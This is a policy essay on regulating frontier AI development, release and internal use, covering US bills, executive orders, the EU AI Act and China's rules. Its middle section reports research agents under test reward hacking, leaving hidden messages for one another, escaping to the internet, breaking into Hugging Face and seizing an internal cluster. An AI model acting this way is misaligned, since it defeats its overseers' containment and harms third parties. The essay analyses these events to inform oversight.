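- The verifier reports at least every six months, and sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
- Within 14 days, the company describes what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary.

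This is a large improvement on the arrangement for Claude Mythos 5.1, under which Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved it. The verifier would also have to issue a supplemental report within seven days if new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

A bad report would not take a model off the market, however. The company must respond to the recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry them out, so it could reply on time that it intended to do nothing. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and these might close the gap. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. For less urgent failures, publicity would be the main pressure on the company unless the rules were strict.

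The company would also choose and pay its verifier, so a lenient one might attract more business. The bill's main safeguard against this is that the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure occurred because the company didn't make that fix. This gives verifiers a good reason to put their concerns in writing. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, welcomes the arrangement because competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law.

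But a licence usually comes into question only after something has gone wrong, and the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The Under Secretary's power to order a new assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings looks more useful. If officials did this regularly and without warning, a lenient verifier would risk being caught before any accident.

The system would take a long time to start. If Congress passed the July text on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier got its licence three months later, the largest developers would then have a year to hire one, and the first report might arrive six months after that, in March 2029. The yearly compliance audits would begin sooner, since the deadline for hiring the first auditor would be one year after enactment.

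Trahan's revised bill, from November 2026, keeps the private verifiers. According to Hashim and colleagues, it has no binding federal safety standards, and it leaves stronger state laws in place, which the July text would not have done. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-led the July bill, has not formally signed on to the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. The MONITOR Act would also rely on private verifiers, unlike the SAFE AI Act.

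Some AI companies want audits too. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews. That makes it harder to argue that audits are unworkable, though we can infer little from a company's support in principle about how much access it would accept.

### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, though no law requires it. The accord, dated 29 September, contained four commitments and no deadlines. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, and Stan lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim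 to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

On this timetable, the companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who starts in early January may have little to audit against besides the company's existing framework. Missing a date also carries no penalty, and a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and wait years for a report.

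The accord still has an advantage over a bill because it begins now. If the auditors get real access, Congress will learn during 2027 how long an audit takes, what it costs and which records companies are reluctant to share. The White House could make the accord much more useful by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, the terms of access and a completion date.

### Whether disclosure is enough

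Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step. They defend it mainly as a response to the evidence dilemma, because companies' disclosures under it give legislators better information for writing later laws.

Critics reply that this leaves the companies in charge. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Encode AI, Public Citizen and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They argued that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose.

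SB 53 can't stop a bad release, as its critics say. A company whose own assessment found a serious danger could publish the finding and release the model the same day, provided its framework allowed this. Few companies would want to publish such a finding, so the duty to disclose probably deters some bad releases, but only if the assessment is honest and competent. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company that tested too little could sincerely report that it had found nothing.

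Officials could easily write the wrong test into a government standard. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that if a standard had set a budget of 2.5 million tokens for cyber tests, those tests would have badly understated what the best models could do. A standard would stay useful for longer if it specified the evidence developers must provide rather than particular scores. It could require developers to test at several token budgets and show whether performance was still rising, to report escapes and thefts of weights even when nobody was hurt, and to give the regulator the unredacted results. California could make most of these changes by amending SB 53, without first deciding how dangerous a model has to be before the state may block it.

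## Rules on training and internal use

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so even full government power to block releases could not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing how well this model and others could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, partly to work out which safeguards a release would need.

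OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They found flaws in a piece of shared internal software that let them leave messages for one another and get online. They then pooled their discoveries, divided up the work and searched other companies' systems for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. Their days of attacks on Hugging Face therefore gained them nothing.

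Researchers call this *reward hacking*: a model gets a good score in a way its developer did not intend. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings for hidden files and test code more and more often as training went on. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common. Several kinds of rule could have applied before the incident became public:

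| Date in 2026 | What happened | Rule that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for others | Tests and monitoring during training |
| Late May | Agents get online, and an OpenAI team notices some of this | A duty to report any failure of containment |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the software, and they get back online the same day | A halt until the company understands the cause |
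| 9–12 July | Agents break into an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face | Secure environments for dangerous tests |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain administrator control of a research cluster | Security against the company's own agents |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it informs Hugging Face and the public | Incident reporting |

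A team saw the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much it mattered. A duty to report failed containment could have given them about six weeks before the first attack on Hugging Face. The warning signs are easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI's monitoring tools in May would probably have caught less than its current ones, which it improved using what it learned from the incident. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' conduct on the same day, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

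A rule that starts at release never applies to a model that stays inside the company. A release rule could cover a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also took part in the intrusion on a smaller scale, but the harm happened during the kind of test such a rule requires. Laws that require more dangerous-capability evaluations should therefore also set conditions for running them safely. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but the state normally receives summaries only every three months. OpenAI's public statement came just 70 days after the agents' first message, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries.

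### Notice, tests and security during training

Requiring developers to notify the regulator of a large training run is the least demanding of the possible rules. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report plans for such runs and explain how they protected the model weights. A useful notice would state where the run will take place, how much computing power it will use and when the developer plans to test the model. The regulator could check the notice against chip purchases, cloud contracts and the data centre's electricity use.

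Developers have to give notice before a training run starts, because the run may be short. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations and about three days to perform 10^25. The duty should also cover large reinforcement learning runs on existing models, since the trouble at OpenAI began in such runs.

Some EU duties apply before a model is released. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start before training does, since a provider usually knows by then that its model will cross the threshold. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also covers risks from a model's development. Under the code of practice, providers run lighter tests at set points in a model's life, for instance after a given amount of training, and protect its weights throughout.

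However, these duties have a large gap. The Act generally exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI's research model might well have fallen outside the Act, at least until its agents got into someone else's systems.

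Regulators could verify developers' tests fairly easily, because developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training. A law could require tests each time the total computing used doubles, and again when reinforcement learning starts. An inspector could later pick a checkpoint at random and repeat the tests, so a developer that had skipped them or misreported the results could be caught. The tests should measure both what the model can do and how often it tries to get around its restrictions, because a rise in such attempts was the warning sign in OpenAI's records. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that California's November recommendations call for independent testing at every stage, including training. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

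Developers already promise to protect their weights. Twelve companies had published safety policies by the end of 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists information security among the measures in these policies against severe risks. It helps to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model with 2 trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at one byte per weight. If those machines can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to copy the model over the network, which gives the company time to notice.

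A regulator could check whether a developer's weights are secure by hiring a red team to try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size. The draft Great American AI Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, evaluate the protection of weights, according to FedScoop. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that CAISI, defence and intelligence agencies and federally funded research centres agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility. Such guidelines also have to treat the developer's own agents as possible intruders, since a developer's agents gained control of a cluster in July without human help.

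### Internal use and automated research

Internal use can mean a few researchers running a model in a sealed environment, thousands of employees using it for everyday coding, or an agent with permission to change the code that trains its successor. A rule could require a developer to retest the model before widening its use or giving it new permissions. An inspector could check compliance by reading the records of which accounts used the model and with what permissions, then comparing the recorded use with the total work the company's chips did. A large unexplained difference would suggest unrecorded use.

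In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". Legislators who follow this advice have to decide whether testing counts as deployment. If internal deployment means only everyday use by staff, the rule would still not have covered the July agents, because OpenAI was testing them. A model can also exceed its limits during government tests, as Claude Mythos 5 did at the UK AI Security Institute. The same containment standard should therefore apply to developers, outside evaluators and public bodies.

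Another concern is the use of models to build new models. Newsroom America describes *recursive self-improvement* as a model designing its own successor without human input. If each model speeds up work on the next, people have less time to test each generation and may lose track of how the newest one was developed.

Governments have no reliable measure of how far AI research has been automated. In August, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act to create one. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the announcement from his office, notes that no federal agency had advance knowledge of the July incident. Under the bill, CAISI would track how well AI systems conduct AI research and test for this ability before release. It could also request developers' internal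 figures, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review.

The bill seems to build on testing agreements between companies and the government, so a company without an agreement might reveal nothing. A power to request figures is also weaker than a duty to supply them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI proposed a disclosure requirement in October.

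A stronger rule would require people to approve important steps in automated research, such as starting a training run or changing the program that calculates a model's rewards. An inspector could check compliance fairly easily by sampling. If 300 decisions picked at random all have a human approval, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such decisions lack one. But people may approve steps without examining them. Someone who approved 2,000 lines of new code after four seconds did not read them, so the inspector should also check how long each review took and how often reviewers refused.

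### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, would put many of these rules into one federal law. Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties among the bill's provisions. States could adopt stronger protections. When the outline appeared, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments, so the text may change.

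The draft's most unusual feature is that it would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. According to Hashim and colleagues, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An evaluator inside a company could follow a model for months, whereas METR had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1.

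The rival bills rely on private verifiers. Khan, discussing a similar proposal from OpenAI, argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. The government would have to recruit people who could earn much more at the companies they inspect. It should also move them between companies, because someone who spends years in one office may start to see risks as colleagues there do. Even evaluators who work inside a company may not hear about problems. If an evaluator had been at OpenAI in late May, the team that saw the forbidden internet access would still have needed a reason to mention it.

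The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The July incident shows why existing law may not be enough. According to The Record, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Crimes usually require some kind of intent, and an ordinary negligence claim requires proof that the company was careless. A clear liability rule would let victims recover their losses without proving the developer's intent. It would also give developers a reason to improve containment in ways no regulator had thought of.

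Liability works less well for the largest dangers, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Victims also have to trace the harm to a developer. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July. If a developer never made such a connection, or kept quiet about it, the victim would have nobody to sue, so liability depends on incident reporting.

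The draft's main weakness is the 18-month wait before most of its measures take effect. If training continued to become six times more efficient each year, developers would need only about a fifteenth of the computing for the same capability by the end of that wait. CAISI would need part of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. But notice of training runs, reports of failed containment and access for officials could take effect within a few months, because they require very little preparation. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but for more than a year there would be no evaluators in place to identify a dangerous one.

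### Limits on the pace of development

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks for an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By August the statement had more than 1,300 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists.

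The signatories know the research better than almost anyone, and some of them would lose money if the research slowed. Others run leading companies that might benefit from limits that kept smaller rivals behind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

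The draft SAFE AI Act would give CAISI the legal power to act on this idea. In the wording Hashim and colleagues quote, CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, and could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capability is hard to enforce when models already score near the top of the available tests. A developer close to the limit would also have a reason to test badly, so government evaluators would have to run the tests themselves. A limit on training compute is easier to check but doesn't account for better methods. If a rule let a developer double its training compute each year while efficiency rose sixfold, its effective compute would still grow twelvefold a year.

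California's SB 27 would instead restrict how the largest developers use computing and new models for research. Lifland and colleagues, who think the bill could slow AI development, describe two limits that would apply from 1 April 2027:

- A very large developer could use only a set percentage of its computing for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and research by AI agents.
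- For a set period after the last change to a frontier model's weights, the developer could train it, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent verifiers would check the companies' monthly safety reports.

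A cap on the share of computing a company may use for research would slow development for long only if the state kept lowering the cap or the company stopped growing. A company with a million chips and a 40% cap could use the equivalent of 400,000 chips for research. If its total computing grew fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing roughly has, the same cap would allow four times as much research. The company could also try to relabel research as work for customers, so inspectors would need to see what its chips were doing.

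The second limit looks easier to enforce, because an inspector can check when the weights last changed and which research accounts used the model. With a three-month delay, a model finished on 1 May could go to customers in May but could not help design its successor until August. If the company changed the weights on 1 July, the wait would restart and last until October. The delay would give outsiders time to find faults in a model before its developer relied on it for research, though they could still miss a fault that appeared only during research.

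### Halting a training run

Halting a training run is technically simple, since the developer can resume later from the last checkpoint. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require companies to build the technical capacity to shut down or slow their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

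An order to stop training would not stop agents that run on a finished model or a saved checkpoint. When OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 19 July, it first stopped the tests in which the agents were running. An order therefore has to specify whether the company must stop updating the weights, running tests, using the model internally, or all of these. It should also set conditions for ending the halt, such as that the test environment has been repaired and that outsiders have tried to break through it and failed.

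A halt in training is harder to verify if the company keeps serving customers, because its data centres may use nearly as much electricity as before, whereas a complete shutdown would cut their use sharply. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to detect because it consists largely of generating text, as serving customers does. An inspector could compare the company's computing with its customer records. If the company runs 200,000 chips and customer use explains only 120,000, it has to account for the other 80,000.

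Inspectors could also record a *hash* of each model's weights, a short code that changes whenever the file changes. If the hash is the same a month later, nobody has updated that file. The company could still have trained a hidden copy or rented chips abroad, so inspectors would also need chip purchase records and staff who could speak to them safely. Until the independent technical checks that Ansari found missing are available, a long halt would depend heavily on records and staff reports.

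### Objections to rules before release

Nobody can know how dangerous a model will be before it exists. A forecast based on training compute may be very wrong, and officials who relied on it might stop the training of a harmless and useful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, add that powerful systems combine several models with other software, which makes a single model a "decidedly suboptimal regulatory target". These are strong objections to letting a regulator forbid training because of what a model might become, but much weaker objections to rules on security and containment, which are less burdensome and do not depend on an accurate forecast. For example, a company can keep a cyberattack test off the internet without knowing how capable its next model will be.

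Rules can also lock developers into outdated methods. OpenAI investigated the incident largely by using other programs to read the agents' written reasoning. If a law required this kind of monitoring everywhere, and models later reasoned in a form people could not read, the law would either block those models or require a useless check. Blocking them might be wise, but a legislature should decide that openly and deliberately. It would be safer to require a result, such as that agents in a test cannot reach outside systems, and let developers choose how to achieve it. Inspectors could then check the result by attacking the test environment themselves.

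Research is harder to inspect than a finished product. A laboratory may run thousands of small experiments, most of which fail, and an outsider may not recognise the important ones. Inspectors would also see trade secrets worth billions of dollars. But large experiments need many chips, which only a few companies have. The regulator could leave small experiments alone and ask about the largest users of computing and any agents with unusual permissions. This approach would miss a discovery that made training much cheaper, so it works better for preventing accidents than for controlling progress.

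A government with staff in every leading laboratory would also gain a great deal of power. It would know about new capabilities before the public did, and could delay a company that had annoyed the president or keep a useful cyberweapon for itself. Politico reports that other governments already worry about Washington's control over American models. Limits on pace could also protect today's leading companies if newcomers had to stay within them. But without oversight, a few executives would have sole control of models that nobody outside had seen. Congress could reduce the danger of government misuse by separating the evaluators from the officials who issue orders, requiring published reasons and letting developers appeal to a court. Duties that apply equally to every large developer also leave less room for favouritism than decisions about individual training runs.

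### Slowing down when rivals do not

Limits in one country may give another the lead. If the United States delayed its developers by a year and China did not, the same dangerous capabilities might still appear, under a government that Washington trusts less. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. The risk of losing a lead depends on how much a rule delays developers. Reporting failed containment takes a few hours of work. Protecting a model's weights helps to preserve a lead, because a rival that steals them gets the results of the research without doing it. A strict cap on research computing would cause a much longer delay, and a country with a lead of only a few months could lose it.

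Axios compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race. But each does best if it races while the others slow down, and worst if it slows down alone, so all of them race. A binding law can solve this among companies in one country. Between countries, each government needs a way to check that the other is keeping its promise. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

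Computing power is the most promising thing to inspect, because the largest training runs are hard to hide and few companies make the chips for them. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department track where American chips go. It also suggests that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

This kind of inspection becomes harder as training methods improve. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could do that in roughly eight days. Inspectors who could find today's largest training runs might miss a run that small, so an agreement would need lower limits each year and better tools for checking smaller data centres. Those tools could take years to build, and governments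 could start on them now without agreeing to slow anything down.

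## Rules on release and use, compared with rules on development

Training is hard to inspect partly because the model isn't finished. Once a developer is ready to release it, officials can run it, attack it and compare it with what people can already use. A government can ask to examine the model before release, or forbid its release until a regulator approves. It can also leave the model unregulated and punish people who use it to do harm. The United States currently makes very firm requests to examine models before release. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed requiring approval, and China already controls the release of public chatbots.

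### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing a ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, notes that the final version cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a voluntary review with these steps:

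1. The agencies develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for concern. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask, while still working on a model, whether it will be covered.
3. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
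4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order's 30-day vetting period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does. A model that officials receive on 1 March could go to partners on 31 March and to the public in April or July. Press accounts often simplify this timing. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), for example, describes up to a month of vetting before public release.

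Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly twice what METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. That is enough time to run simulated cyberattacks at several token budgets, but not to run anything like the Boston virus trial, which took a summer. The order does not call for biological tests, so it would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was mediocre at hacking.

The order also gives officials no power to act on a bad result. It expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

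### A review with secret thresholds

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those companies and Meta had not seen details before a White House meeting that week (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

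There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A foreign government that saw the threshold would learn which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer that saw the questions could train a model to do badly on them. But the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order does not classify the framework itself, and observers had expected to see details.

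The secrecy is hardest on companies that were not at the meeting. They have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, and may not be able to tell whether their next model is likely to be covered. In early August, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff wrote to the administration (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). Their letter requested an unclassified account within 30 days of how the government decides that a model is risky enough to restrict (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The White House could meet most of this request by publishing the procedure, the deadlines and the kinds of ability it tests for, while keeping the test questions secret, as examination boards do.

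### How voluntary the review is

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how the arrangement works in practice. On 26 June the company gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Officials had restricted the launch, though briefly, more than a month before the framework for such reviews existed.

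The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. Two weeks before OpenAI's preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models, which the think tank reads as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI has not said it felt threatened, and it may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Even so, any company that saw what happened to Anthropic would hesitate to refuse a request.

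The left-leaning think tank also worries about favouritism. In its hypothetical examples, a president gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. It accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to require published reasons, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

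The lack of an appeal is a problem under any president. A company can challenge an order in court, but has little to challenge when it has agreed to a request. In this respect, a licensing law could protect developers better than the present system, because refusing a license would be a formal decision with reasons that a judge could review.

### Licensing and the MONITOR Act

Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and many colleagues set out the early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They argued that frontier models can develop dangerous abilities without warning, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a model after release, and that abilities spread quickly once someone has shown how to produce them. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what was being built, and some means of enforcement,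 which might include licences to develop or release the most dangerous models. But they thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023.

Several bills have since taken up parts of this idea. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office under a Commerce Department official. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) calls this an approval framework, though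 requiring a test does not in itself require a model to pass. A year later Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and impose a *duty of care*, an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 as part of a package on frontier AI, according to his news release (carried by Targeted News Service). The act would forbid the release of an advanced model until a regulator in the Commerce Department approved it. Private verification organisations would carry out much of the examination, and stronger state laws would remain in force, as Hashim and colleagues note.

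Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued in September that Congress had already failed once by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring them everywhere. The bill has little chance of passing soon. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so Schiff will have to reintroduce it, this time to a Democratic majority.

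The value of a licensing law depends heavily on its procedure, including which changes to a model require a new application. Suppose a developer finishes a new version every 60 days and each review takes 30. Each version then reaches customers a month late, halfway through its time as the developer's newest model. If the rule covers every change, even a repair to a broken safety filter has to wait for approval. Developers should therefore be able to tighten safeguards at once and tell the regulator afterwards.

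The law also needs a rule for when the regulator misses its deadline. Anyone who keeps the regulator short of staff would benefit from automatic approval, while automatic refusal would let officials block a product by not acting on the application. A reasonable compromise is to allow the regulator one extension, with written reasons, after which the developer can ask a court to order a decision.

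Judges hearing an appeal are badly placed to decide whether a model would help someone make a virus, but they can decide whether officials followed published standards and considered the developer's evidence. Secret thresholds would make even that difficult, because the developer's lawyers could not see the standard the model had failed.

### What licensing costs

Licensing delays every model, including the harmless ones. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer and its customers $250 million, and a month of review would halve the chance that the model causes a $20 billion disaster. The review then pays for itself if the initial chance was above 2.5%. Few people would put the risk of an ordinary new chatbot near that high, but for a model that had completed a difficult simulated attack, 2.5% might be too low. This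 favours a review of a week or two for every covered model and a longer one only for models that the short review flags.

Licensing also favours companies that can afford it. A review with a fixed cost of $2 million would add about 1.4% to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at the prices assumed earlier, but 14% to a run of 10^25. The regulator could charge smaller companies less, or pay for their reviews itself. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July text of the FRONTIER Act instead places its heavier duties on companies whose AI spending, counted over 36 months and including affiliates, is above certain levels. This spares small firms those duties, but a spending threshold would not suit a licence meant to stop dangerous releases by anyone.

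The arguments about cost and market power have merit, but they mostly concern the design of the licence. The danger of political abuse is harder to remove through better design, because someone must have the power to refuse a licence, and a government can use that power for political ends, as China has shown.

### China's control of public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require a company to carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities if it offers the public a service able to influence opinion or "mobilise" society. That includes most general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the system.

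TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, describes the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and puts a sample of at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025.

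The limit on needless refusals is a good idea that other governments could copy, because without it a developer could pass a safety test with a model that refuses nearly everything. The test would be little use against the dangers that worry American legislators, since most of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, such as political material, discrimination and violations of people's rights, and a list of questions does not show whether an agent can break into a network.

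After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, retrain the model or take similar steps, and report to the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have also required labels on AI-generated content. Because the Interim Measures do not cover in-house development, a Chinese laboratory that ran cyberattack tests like those OpenAI ran in July would not need to pass this assessment first.

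The Measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values", so the procedure that checks for dangerous content also keeps out political speech. The Center for American Progress fears that officials in the United States could similarly demand, in secret, changes to a model's political content before clearing it. American courts would probably strike down such a demand if they learned of it. A licensing statute should therefore list the severe harms that can justify a refusal, forbid any other ground and require officials to put every condition in writing.

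### Regulating uses instead of models

Many critics of licensing would regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, his July 2023 reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that it is safe without crippling it. He also argued that licensing would concentrate a very useful technology in a few companies and the governments that supervise them, and would shut out many people who could find faults and build defences. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, compared models to electric motors in opposing California's SB 1047 in 2024. A motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and Ng thought it made more sense to regulate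 the product than the motor.

Ng's comparison works well for much ordinary harm. Hospital regulators can recognise a misdiagnosis and labour courts know how to handle discrimination in hiring, so neither has to predict every use of a model. A rule on use also covers an employer who discriminates with a spreadsheet instead of a model, and it doesn't restrict what researchers build. The EU's AI Act has both rules on models and separate duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants.

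American criminal law already covers many harmful uses of AI. In his June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. The order creates no new crime, and there is little need for one to cover deliberate hacking.

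Punishing people for harmful uses of a model doesn't work when no user intends the harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Companies can still be liable for carelessness, but that makes them responsible for how they develop and test their models, so it is in effect a rule on development.

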